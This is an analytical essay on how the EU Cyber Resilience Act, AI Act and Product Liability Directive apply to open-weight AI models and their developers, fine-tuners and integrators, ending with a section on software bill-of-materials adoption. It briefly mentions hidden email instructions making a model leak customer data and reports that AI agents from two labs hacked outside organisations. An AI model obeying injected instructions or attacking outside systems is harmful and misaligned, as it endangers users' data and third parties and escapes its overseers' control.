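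Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, but this supports CMS only if it makes the model less secure, because the CRA's requirements concern cybersecurity, such as protection against unauthorised access and the confidentiality of data. A fine-tuned model is less secure in this sense if hidden instructions in an email can more easily make it send out customer data, but not if it has only become more willing to insult people.

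None of this makes much difference to the company selling customer-service software, which is a manufacturer whether or not anybody fine-tuned the model. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance treats anyone who assembles components into a new product under their own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, even if they adapted the components. CMS reaches the same conclusion about companies that integrate models, and on this point its reading is well supported.

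The question matters more for a firm that sells a fine-tuned model by itself. Such a firm develops a product and markets it under its own name, so it probably meets the ordinary definition of a manufacturer (assuming again that weights are software). It might prefer to be a modifier because, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, a modifier is responsible only for the part it modified if the change doesn't affect the cybersecurity of the whole product. An adapter is a separate file, so the firm could at least point to the part it had added, although the adapter may change the behaviour of the entire model. Full fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the model, in which case nobody can isolate the modified part.

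A company's own update can also bring a product sold before 11 December 2027 under the main rules if it substantially modifies the product. The draft guidance would then have required the manufacturer to bring the entire product into compliance, but Orrick reports that the final guidance does not. A company that puts a newly fine-tuned model into an older product in 2028 might therefore have to assess only the model and whatever it affects.

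### Four releases

Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight models from companies that also sell access to models. OLMo comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as the weights, and licenses the models under Apache 2.0.

The classification of the three companies' models depends largely on the exact licence, which a developer's earlier releases may not predict. Mistral released Large 2 for research only and sold commercial licences separately, but it released Large 3 under Apache 2.0. The classifications below are therefore conditional, and they assume that weights are software, that the publisher gives enough support to be a steward, and that the three companies keep their training data private.

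| Release | Publisher's business | If the weights are the source code | If the source code includes training code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Sells hosted access and services | Steward under a licence like Large 3's, manufacturer under one like Large 2's | Probably manufacturer |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Sells hosted access | Probably steward under a licence like Kimi K2's | Probably manufacturer |
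| Ergo | Sells cloud services, including hosted models | Steward under a standard open-source licence, probably manufacturer under a restrictive one | Probably manufacturer |
| OLMo | Non-profit research | Steward, or no duties | Steward, or no duties |

Even a steward's duties may not apply to OLMo, because they cover only software intended for commercial activities. Ai2 describes OLMo models in its model cards as intended for research and education, although the licence lets companies use them as they like.

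If weights are not software, none of the four publishers has duties for them under the Act. If they are, a publisher that counts as a manufacturer already has reporting duties, but a steward has no duties until December 2027.

### What the product's manufacturer must do in any case

A company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU under its own name is the manufacturer of that product, regardless of how the other questions are answered. The essential requirements apply to the whole product, so the company has to assess what an attacker could do through the weights, even if they are only data.

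According to Orrick's account of the final guidance, manufacturers do not become responsible for an open-source component's own compliance with the CRA, but they must exercise due diligence in choosing it and make sure that the product complies with the component inside. CMS slightly overstates this duty when it writes that manufacturers are liable for third-party components as for their own software. The company would not infringe the CRA because the laboratory failed to write a cybersecurity policy, but it could if its product leaked customer data because of the laboratory's model.

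The company has this responsibility only if it supplies a product. If its clients use the software only through a web browser, the European Commission's FAQ treats the software as a service outside the CRA. If they install an application that relies on a model running on the company's servers, the server side counts as part of the product when the application can't perform one of its functions without it and the company developed it or had it developed.

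According to Addleshaw Goddard, the company must report a flaw in the base model to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product. It must still deal with the flaw and tell whoever maintains the model, unless the maintainer already knows or the model no longer has one. If the laboratory has stopped maintaining the model, there may be nobody else to provide a fix.

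The company would then have to deal with the problem alone. Garberding estimates that a manufacturer can add filters around a model within hours, but that these don't fix the underlying problem. Further fine-tuning takes days and reduces the risk without removing it. Full retraining might work but takes weeks or months, and a company that downloaded its model usually has neither the data nor the computing power to attempt it.

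## What does the EU AI Act already ask of open-weight developers?

The EU AI Act regulates AI models directly, so an authority can apply it without first deciding whether weights are software. Its duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can place a model on the market by uploading its weights to a public repository. The provider is then the developer, not the site that hosts the files. As under the CRA, the model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, but it may be supplied for free.

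The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Models with about a billion parameters typically reach that figure. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing power its training took. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

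### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53(1) gives providers four duties:

- to write technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- to give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including when rightsholders have opted out of text and data mining;
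- to publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The technical documentation is the closest of these to an AI bill of materials. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's summary, lists the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters among the documentation's contents. Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

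Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt a developer from the first two duties, and from appointing a representative, if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and information on the model's use. The developer must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, and cooperate with authorities under Article 53(3), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

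According to the Act's recitals, a model released in this way is already highly transparent. The Commission explains that the other two duties remain because an open release may reveal little about the training data or about how the developer complied with copyright law. Nobody can tell from the weights which tests the laboratory ran or how the model did on them, but an exempt laboratory also doesn't have to document the tests or their results. If the laboratory in the customer-service example is exempt, the company has no right to ask it for this information.

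### Licences and business models that qualify

The exemption requires an open licence for the model, but a laboratory can keep its training data and code private and still qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require people to give attribution and to distribute derivatives under the same or comparable terms. A laboratory may also verify its users' identities for safety reasons, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

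A licence fails if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. It also fails if it restricts use above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does. Kimi K2's licence probably qualifies, because the one condition it adds for large products is a form of attribution.

The guidelines are less consistent about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use beyond attribution and sharing terms, while another lets a licence rule out uses that would seriously endanger the public or people's fundamental rights. These limits must be proportionate to the danger and apply the same objective standards to all users. A laboratory that forbids people to build weapons with its model could therefore probably keep the exemption. The same clause might cause more trouble under the CRA, whose definition of open-source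 software doesn't explicitly allow for it.

The information on use published with the weights must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it into other systems.

The developer must not monetise the model either. The European Commission counts each of the following as monetisation:

- letting academics use the model for free while charging businesses;
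- making users buy support before they can get access;
- offering the model only on the developer's own platform, with a fee or paid advertising;
- requiring personal data for anything other than the model's security.

A developer can offer optional paid services without losing the exemption, even if they include a premium version with more features. A laboratory that publishes its weights and sells hosted access to the same model should keep the exemption, since anyone can still download the model for free. But if it asks for email addresses before the download and uses them for marketing, it loses the exemption. It would then have to write the two sets of documents and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. That is much less than a manufacturer has to do under the CRA.

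### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. For many language models, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. The total also includes the computing power the same developer used for later fine-tuning and to generate private synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

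The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties, which come from Article 55:

- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assessing and reducing systemic risks;
- monitoring, reporting and dealing with serious incidents;
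- protecting the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Openness was the reason for exempting developers from transparency duties, but it doesn't make a powerful model any less dangerous. Someone planning a cyberattack can download the model too. This is why an open licence does not exempt anyone from Article 55. It is less obvious why the documentation duties also apply again to powerful models. One plausible reason is that the authorities need the documentation to check whether the developer has assessed the risks properly.

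A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission compares it with the best models at the time, so a large open-weight model that trails them might avoid the added duties. However, the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument, and the provider can't use the model's built-in safeguards to support it.

Some of these duties fit open weights poorly. Protecting a model from theft matters only until its developer publishes it. After that, the developer can report the incidents it hears about, but it can't monitor copies running on other people's machines. The Commission can also demand that a provider recall a model from the market, which would stop new downloads from the provider but leave existing copies in use.

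### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for its training, so the threshold is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the small team fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations, it uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/120,000 of the threshold. To become a provider, the team would have to train the model on about 12 trillion tokens.

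If the team doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. For the model above, the lower figure corresponds to about 3.3 trillion tokens, so the test is stricter for a team that lacks the information. An exempt laboratory doesn't have to publish its model's training compute.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. A developer whose modification does meet it has to document only its own changes, including any new training data, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the developer who modified it takes on all the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

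The test is awkward for merges. The guidelines count the training behind the combined weights towards the merged model's total, even though merging itself takes almost no training and would fall far below the threshold on its own. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each could therefore produce a model above the systemic-risk threshold, and it is unclear whether the team that merged them would then have to notify anyone.

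A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. If a laboratory supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. The company would then have to provide a summary of training data that it may never have seen.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

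The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission chose companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. It did not name them, but some may be open-weight developers, since open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

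The best-known cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked them for more details, and that an open letter was urging it to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The Commission has limited staff for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

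The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. The customer-service company could use it to report the laboratory for not publishing a training summary, but not for missing technical documentation if the laboratory was exempt from writing any.

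The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, does not appear to have changed the duties in Articles 53 to 55. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, it rolled back nothing already in force. None of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concerns these duties. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. Its text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also copies the CRA's rule on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems into the AI Act, but the recitals state that the relationship between the two laws should not change.

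### Who signed the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance in another way and may receive more requests for information. The Code helps an exempt developer mainly with its copyright policy, because the transparency chapter covers documents that exempt developers don't have to write.

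The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral, Amazon, Google and IBM as signatories, all of which have published weights for some of their models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. As of September 2026, the list did not include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Ai2. Meta had refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Several of the most important open-weight developers therefore have to convince the AI Office individually that they comply with the Act.

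### Comparison with a steward's duties

| | Exempt open model (AI Act) | Open model with systemic risk (AI Act) | Steward's software (CRA, from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required | Not required |
| Vulnerabilities | No duty to handle them | Must reduce systemic risks and protect the model | Policy must foster effective handling |
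| Reports to authorities | None | Serious incidents | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, depending on the steward's involvement |
| Cooperation with authorities | Required | Required | Required |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |

The AI Act already requires developers to publish more about their training data than a steward's duties would, and the Commission can fine those who don't. The Act can also apply to an individual who places a model on the market, whereas a steward must be a legal person.

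The AI Act requires less of most open-weight developers on security than the CRA requires of stewards. If a researcher tells a laboratory how to bypass its model's safety training, and the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, Article 53 does not require the laboratory to fix the flaw or warn anyone. The laboratory must publicly describe the model's limitations to keep its exemption, but the guidelines don't specify whether it must add flaws discovered after release. If the model is above that threshold, the laboratory must keep reducing systemic risks throughout the model's life and keep its information for companies that build on the model up to date.

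The Act requires little documentation of a model's lineage. The small team is far below the modifier threshold, so it doesn't have to name its base model or describe the data it added. The laboratory's own later versions don't necessarily get separate records either, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. A company trying to find out whether a flaw affects the version it downloaded would need a more specific record.

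Article 53 doesn't require a machine-readable format. The Code's model documentation form is a Word file. An engineer can read it, but a program can't reliably match its contents against a vulnerability database the way it can match an SBOM entry for torch.

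## Who pays when an open-weight model causes harm?

Authorities enforce the AI Act and the CRA, and the fines under these laws don't go to people injured by a product. Those people can claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which requires a manufacturer to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care.

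Suppose a firm sells hospitals an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drugs. The firm licensed the assistant's model from a start-up with ten employees, which had fine-tuned a laboratory's open-weight model on medical texts. A nurse asks how often a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate. The correct answer is once a week, but the assistant answers that the dose is daily. The nurse follows the advice, and the patient suffers severe poisoning. The patient could try to claim compensation from the firm, the start-up or the laboratory.

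The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, reports that a correction made the start a day earlier. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that it was disputed whether that directive covered software as a product. The laboratory might therefore argue that weights it first published in 2025 fall under the old rules, even if the firm's assistant is new.

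A directive gives the patient no claim against a private company until national law implements it, and many member states are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, published on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Where a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

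### What the patient has to prove

The patient must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It compensates only natural persons for damage they suffer, so the hospital can't claim its own extra costs, although an insurer that paid for the patient's treatment may be able to take over the patient's claim. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. If the customer-service product from the earlier example leaked someone's personal data, that person would have to rely on data protection law, but they could claim under the directive if it erased family photos they had not backed up.

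A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and any ability to learn after release. Under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling nurses to check every answer would not be enough to protect the firm.

Proving a defect in a language model would be difficult without help from the court. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity still makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the patient needs to show only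 that it is likely. The recitals give AI as an example of such complexity and add that a claimant need not explain how the system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

### When open-source software is exempt

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit organisation usually isn't either. As under the CRA, charging a price or requiring personal data for unrelated purposes makes the supply commercial.

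A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, even though the software's developers are not. The exemption therefore leaves the patient with one fewer possible defendant, but the patient can still bring a claim against the manufacturer.

It is less clear how the directive treats a company that gives away its weights and sells hosted access to the same model. The directive has no equivalent of the CRA's recital on software that its manufacturer doesn't monetise, and one of its recitals lists products supplied free in a sponsoring campaign as an example of commercial supply. Januschewsky, who is about to release his first app, suspects that a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exemption, but he isn't sure. A court wouldn't have to adopt the CRA's more generous test, but it could, since the two laws define making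 a product available on the market in nearly the same words.

### Are weights a product or information?

The recitals treat software as a product because it can cause damage when it runs. They exclude information, including e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software", and the Commission's draft guidance on the CRA repeats the exclusion. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), slides from the German medical technology association, describes the same division in Germany's bill, which covers AI systems but not pure source code. The directive doesn't mention model weights.

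A laboratory could argue that weights are only the content of a digital file, which does nothing until a program loads it. The directive's recitals state that digital files as such are not products, except for files that control machines such as 3D printers. Lawmakers evidently could have made a similar exception for weights, but they did not.

I think the patient has a better argument, based on why information is excluded. People read an e-book or a page of source code, and it does harm only if somebody acts on it or turns it into a working program. Weights are more like a compiled program, which also needs other software to run. The firm loads them without anyone reading them, and they largely determine the answer.

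A laboratory would benefit under both laws if model weights counted as source code. It could then be a steward under the CRA, and "mere source code" is not a product under the directive. The patient could reply that the laboratory released something ready to use. Many Python programs run directly from their source code, and it would be strange if that exempted them all from the directive.

The laboratory might be liable even if weights are not a product, because the directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible". One recital requires the component to be a product in its own right if somebody added it outside the control of the main product's manufacturer. That could imply that a component the manufacturer built in deliberately need not be a product. However, the definition of a manufacturer refers to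 someone who makes a product, so a court could reject this reading.

### What each defendant could plead

The firm is in the weakest position. It sells the assistant under its own name and is liable for any defective component it built in, even if the component was free. Running the model on its own servers doesn't remove that liability, because the directive, unlike the CRA, covers software supplied as a service. The nurse's failure to check the dose doesn't reduce what the firm owes the patient, although national law may let the firm recover part of the money from the hospital.

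The firm might argue that the harm came from the answer, which is information. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The assistant differs from a newspaper because its software produces the advice when it runs. If the firm's argument succeeded, the directive would cover very little of the harm that chatbots can do.

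The firm's other main argument is the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the firm itself knew is irrelevant. The defence fails if a few test questions about methotrexate would have revealed the error. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to disallow the defence entirely.

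The start-up sold its model, so it is probably liable as the manufacturer of a component. It would be exempt if it had published the model for free and outside any business. The start-up could argue that the assistant's design caused the error, for example because the firm's software cut the words "once a week" from the drug leaflet it passed to the model.

The start-up might also argue that the defect was in the base model. Someone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product is not liable for defects in parts the modification did not affect. As under the CRA, it is hard to show that a defect lies in such a part after full fine-tuning. The defence is meant for people who modify a product already on the market, so it may not be available if the laboratory's release was non-commercial.

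Because the start-up is a small enterprise, the firm can agree by contract not to recover compensation from it. The patient can still sue the start-up.

The laboratory has the most defences. It can argue that it never placed the model on the market, that weights are not a product, and that the defect probably didn't exist when it released them. Open weights make it unusually easy to test whether the defect existed at release, because the patient's expert can download the base model and ask it the same question many times. If only the fine-tuned version recommends a daily dose, the laboratory should escape liability. If both versions do, it can still argue that people aren't entitled to expect clinical accuracy from a general-purpose model.

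A weakness that researchers discover after release was in the weights from the start, so the laboratory would need the development-risk defence to avoid liability for it. The laboratory could also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, but only while the model remains within its control. Its control over copies on other people's machines is doubtful, even though it can publish a corrected version.

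If more than one of the three is liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek a share from the others under national law. The liability disclaimers in licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT don't bind the patient, but they could make it harder for the firm to recover money from the laboratory. If the laboratory is outside the EU, the patient could also claim from its importer or authorised representative. Most exempt open-weight developers don't need a representative under the AI Act, so the patient would probably sue the firm.

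### Fault law without the AI Liability Directive

If the firm is insolvent and the laboratory is exempt, the patient may have to rely on national fault law, which the directive leaves in place. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, for instance, anyone who negligently injures another person's health must pay compensation. The patient would have to show what precautions a careful laboratory would have taken for a hospital it did not know about, and that those precautions would have prevented the injury.

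The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

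The withdrawal matters less for defective products, because the Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. It matters more for claims against non-commercial developers and for losses such as discrimination. National law can still help claimants. Reed Smith describes a Danish plan to keep a fault-based rule for distributors. Under that rule, once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, the distributor must prove that it didn't make the product dangerous.

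The AI Act doesn't give the patient a right to compensation. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, and that Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the Act was already a full rulebook. The harder problem is how to divide responsibility along the chain of developers. The Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discussed this, among other subjects, with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

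### A missing SBOM or security policy as evidence

A missing SBOM would not trigger the presumption of a defect in the methotrexate case. The presumption applies only if the broken rule was meant to protect against the damage that occurred, and SBOMs exist to manage security vulnerabilities. The CRA also may not apply to the assistant, because the CRA excludes medical devices, and software that guides treatment is normally a medical device.

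Now suppose that in 2028 an attacker uses a published flaw in the customer-service product to erase someone's family photos. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability. The missing SBOM is much more relevant here, though the company could still argue that a list of components doesn't stop attacks. The victim would do better to rely on the CRA's requirement to fix vulnerabilities without delay, and use the missing SBOM to explain why the company overlooked the flaw.

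The court could also order the company to compile a list of components from information it already holds. But a company that never recorded which base model it used can't disclose it, and the victim may not learn that there is another possible defendant. The three-year period for bringing a claim starts only once the victim knows, or should know, who is liable. The laboratory could therefore face a claim long after the company does, though normally no more than ten years after placing the model on the market.

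The directive does not normally cover a steward's software, so a steward's lack of a security policy would matter mainly under fault law. A court deciding whether a laboratory was careless could consider whether the laboratory had the policy that the CRA requires. The steward's exemption from administrative fines does not protect it from a claim under fault law. A laboratory that has a good policy and follows it could use the policy in its defence.

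### Three tests for open source

inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis from a French consultancy, summarises the EU's three tests as commercial activity under the CRA, licence and publication under the AI Act, and free supply under the Product Liability Directive. The last label is misleading on its own, because free supply is not enough if it forms part of a commercial activity, as inno3 acknowledges.

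A developer can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a non-profit institute publishes a model's weights for free under Apache 2.0, sells hospitals a ready-to-install copy, and spends any surplus on research. The table compares the institute with a company that gives away its weights under the same licence and sells hosted access. The table assumes that weights are software and that both models are below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold.

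| | CRA | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Open-source software that is not supplied commercially | Open licence, published weights and information, no monetisation of the model | Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity |
| Result of passing | A steward's duties, or none | No technical documentation or information for integrators | No liability under the directive |
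| Non-profit institute | Passes under the draft guidance if the weights are the source code | Passes, because the paid copy is optional | Fails for the copies it sells |
| Company with paid hosting | Probably passes if the weights are the source code | Passes | Uncertain |

The institute could therefore have only a steward's duties under the CRA and still owe compensation to a patient injured by a copy it sold.

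## How widely have software bills of materials been adopted?

A company can make an SBOM for its own use, give it to a customer or an authority, or publish it. Laws differ in which of these they require. Studies also differ in which they count, which is one reason estimates of adoption vary so widely. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) found that 78% of the organisations it surveyed had started to adopt SBOMs, while *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) found SBOMs in only 0.56% of the open-source projects it searched.

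### What each mandate requires

The US government first promoted SBOMs through its own purchasing. In May 2021, a few months after news broke that attackers had breached federal agencies through a SolarWinds software update, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028. Under the order, NTIA listed the minimum contents of an SBOM, the standards agency NIST had to write guidance that included giving SBOMs to buyers, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to make agencies follow that guidance (Federal Times, 2022).

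OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022) required agencies to collect a statement from each software producer that it followed NIST's secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM when they invited bids, depending on how critical the software was. The agency kept the SBOM unless the producer had posted it publicly.

This rule required a supplier to provide an SBOM only if an agency asked for one, but academic papers often overstate it. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023) and *Charting the Path to SBOM Adoption* (Kloeg, Ding and colleagues, 2024) both describe SBOMs as a requirement for companies selling software to the US government.

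Biden signed another cybersecurity order in January 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The Trump administration then dropped a plan to add the collection of producers' statements to the federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In January 2026 the administration rescinded the 2022 rules. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls them "unproven and burdensome" but still lets agencies contractually require producers to supply a current SBOM on request.

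The change matters more for the statements, which had been compulsory, than for SBOMs, which agencies could choose to demand both before and after it. The 2026 Minimum Elements are only guidance, so agencies still have that choice.

Medical devices are the main exception in the United States. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM when they apply to market a device. The SBOM must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

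The CRA will require an SBOM for a much wider range of products. According to ENISA's summary, a manufacturer must write the SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format, include at least the top-level dependencies, and keep it up to date throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must give it to market surveillance authorities on request but doesn't have to make it public. The company selling customer-service software will therefore need an SBOM, but the CRA gives its clients no right to see it.

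| Rule | Must the supplier produce an SBOM? | Who receives it? | Must the supplier publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement, September 2022 to January 2026 | Only if the agency asks | The agency | No |
| US federal procurement since January 2026 | Only if the contract says so | The agency, on request | No |
| US medical devices since March 2023 | Yes, if the device can connect to the internet | The FDA, with the application | No |
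| CRA from 11 December 2027 | Yes | Market surveillance authorities, on request | No |

Because none of these rules requires publication, a search for public SBOMs can't measure how many suppliers comply.

### What organisations told ENISA

ENISA's survey received 334 responses at the end of 2025. Almost 65% came from organisations based in the EU and more than 65% from organisations with over 250 employees. More than 80% came from companies that the CRA directly affects. These organisations have more reason than most to be interested in SBOMs, so the survey probably overstates adoption in the wider economy.

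More than half of the 78%, or 44% of the total, were only running a pilot or had adopted SBOMs to a limited extent. Another 25% used them broadly in their products, and 9% had a mature process with full automation.

The smallest firms appear to be furthest ahead. Among microenterprises, 23% had a mature process, as did 25% of small enterprises, compared with 4% of medium-sized and 6% of large ones. However, no medium-sized enterprise said it had yet to start. Micro and small enterprises together made up only 16% of the sample, or about 53 respondents, so those with a mature process number roughly a dozen. Some of these may provide SBOM tools or services themselves, since that was the second most common way microenterprises dealt with SBOMs. I wouldn't conclude that small manufacturers are ready for the CRA, especially as 26% of small enterprises were unclear about its SBOM duties.

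CycloneDX was the most common format, at 44%. It comes from the security non-profit OWASP and focuses on vulnerabilities. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format that began as a way of recording licences, had 29%. The rest used a proprietary format (17%) or no standard format (11%), and may have to switch, since the CRA requires a commonly used format.

Respondents gave these as their main uses for SBOMs:

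- finding and patching vulnerabilities (29%);
- checking open-source licences (22%);
- meeting regulatory requirements (19%);
- assessing the risks of third-party software (14%);
- keeping an inventory of components (13%).

In ENISA's survey, 62% of respondents said it was quite or extremely difficult to make SBOMs highly complete. On the same measure, 61% had difficulty with the availability and quality of suppliers' SBOMs, and 58% with matching components to vulnerability records. ENISA's summary sets the 62% beside a figure of 28% for a lack of skills or staff, but the two aren't comparable because the 28% counts only "quite a lot" answers, not "extremely". A company can hire staff to deal with some of these difficulties, but it can't make its suppliers' SBOMs complete by itself.

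The CRA seems to be changing what companies do. It had "significantly accelerated" investment in SBOM tools for 43% of respondents and had a moderate influence on another 29%. ENISA estimates that 79% of organisations will be mature enough by the time the law fully applies, which looks optimistic to me. Only 57% expected to reach that level within 18 months, while 30% said they would need two years or more and 12% couldn't give an estimate. The survey took place about two years before the deadline, so the 79% must include organisations that expect to finish just before it.

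Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. *BOMs Away!* cites a Linux Foundation survey of about 400 organisations, which estimated that 78% would use SBOMs in 2022 and 88% in 2023. ENISA surveyed a different group, but adoption among its respondents had only just reached 78% at the end of 2025, and more than half of the adopters were still at the pilot or limited stage.

### Counting SBOMs in open-source projects

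Researchers can look for SBOM files in open-source projects instead of asking people about them. Novikov and colleagues took 26,625 of the most popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, across a range of programming languages, and added 198 found by searching another index for text typical of SBOMs. They searched the source code and latest releases, and discarded files that were test data, belonged to someone else's package or stated only the project's own licence.

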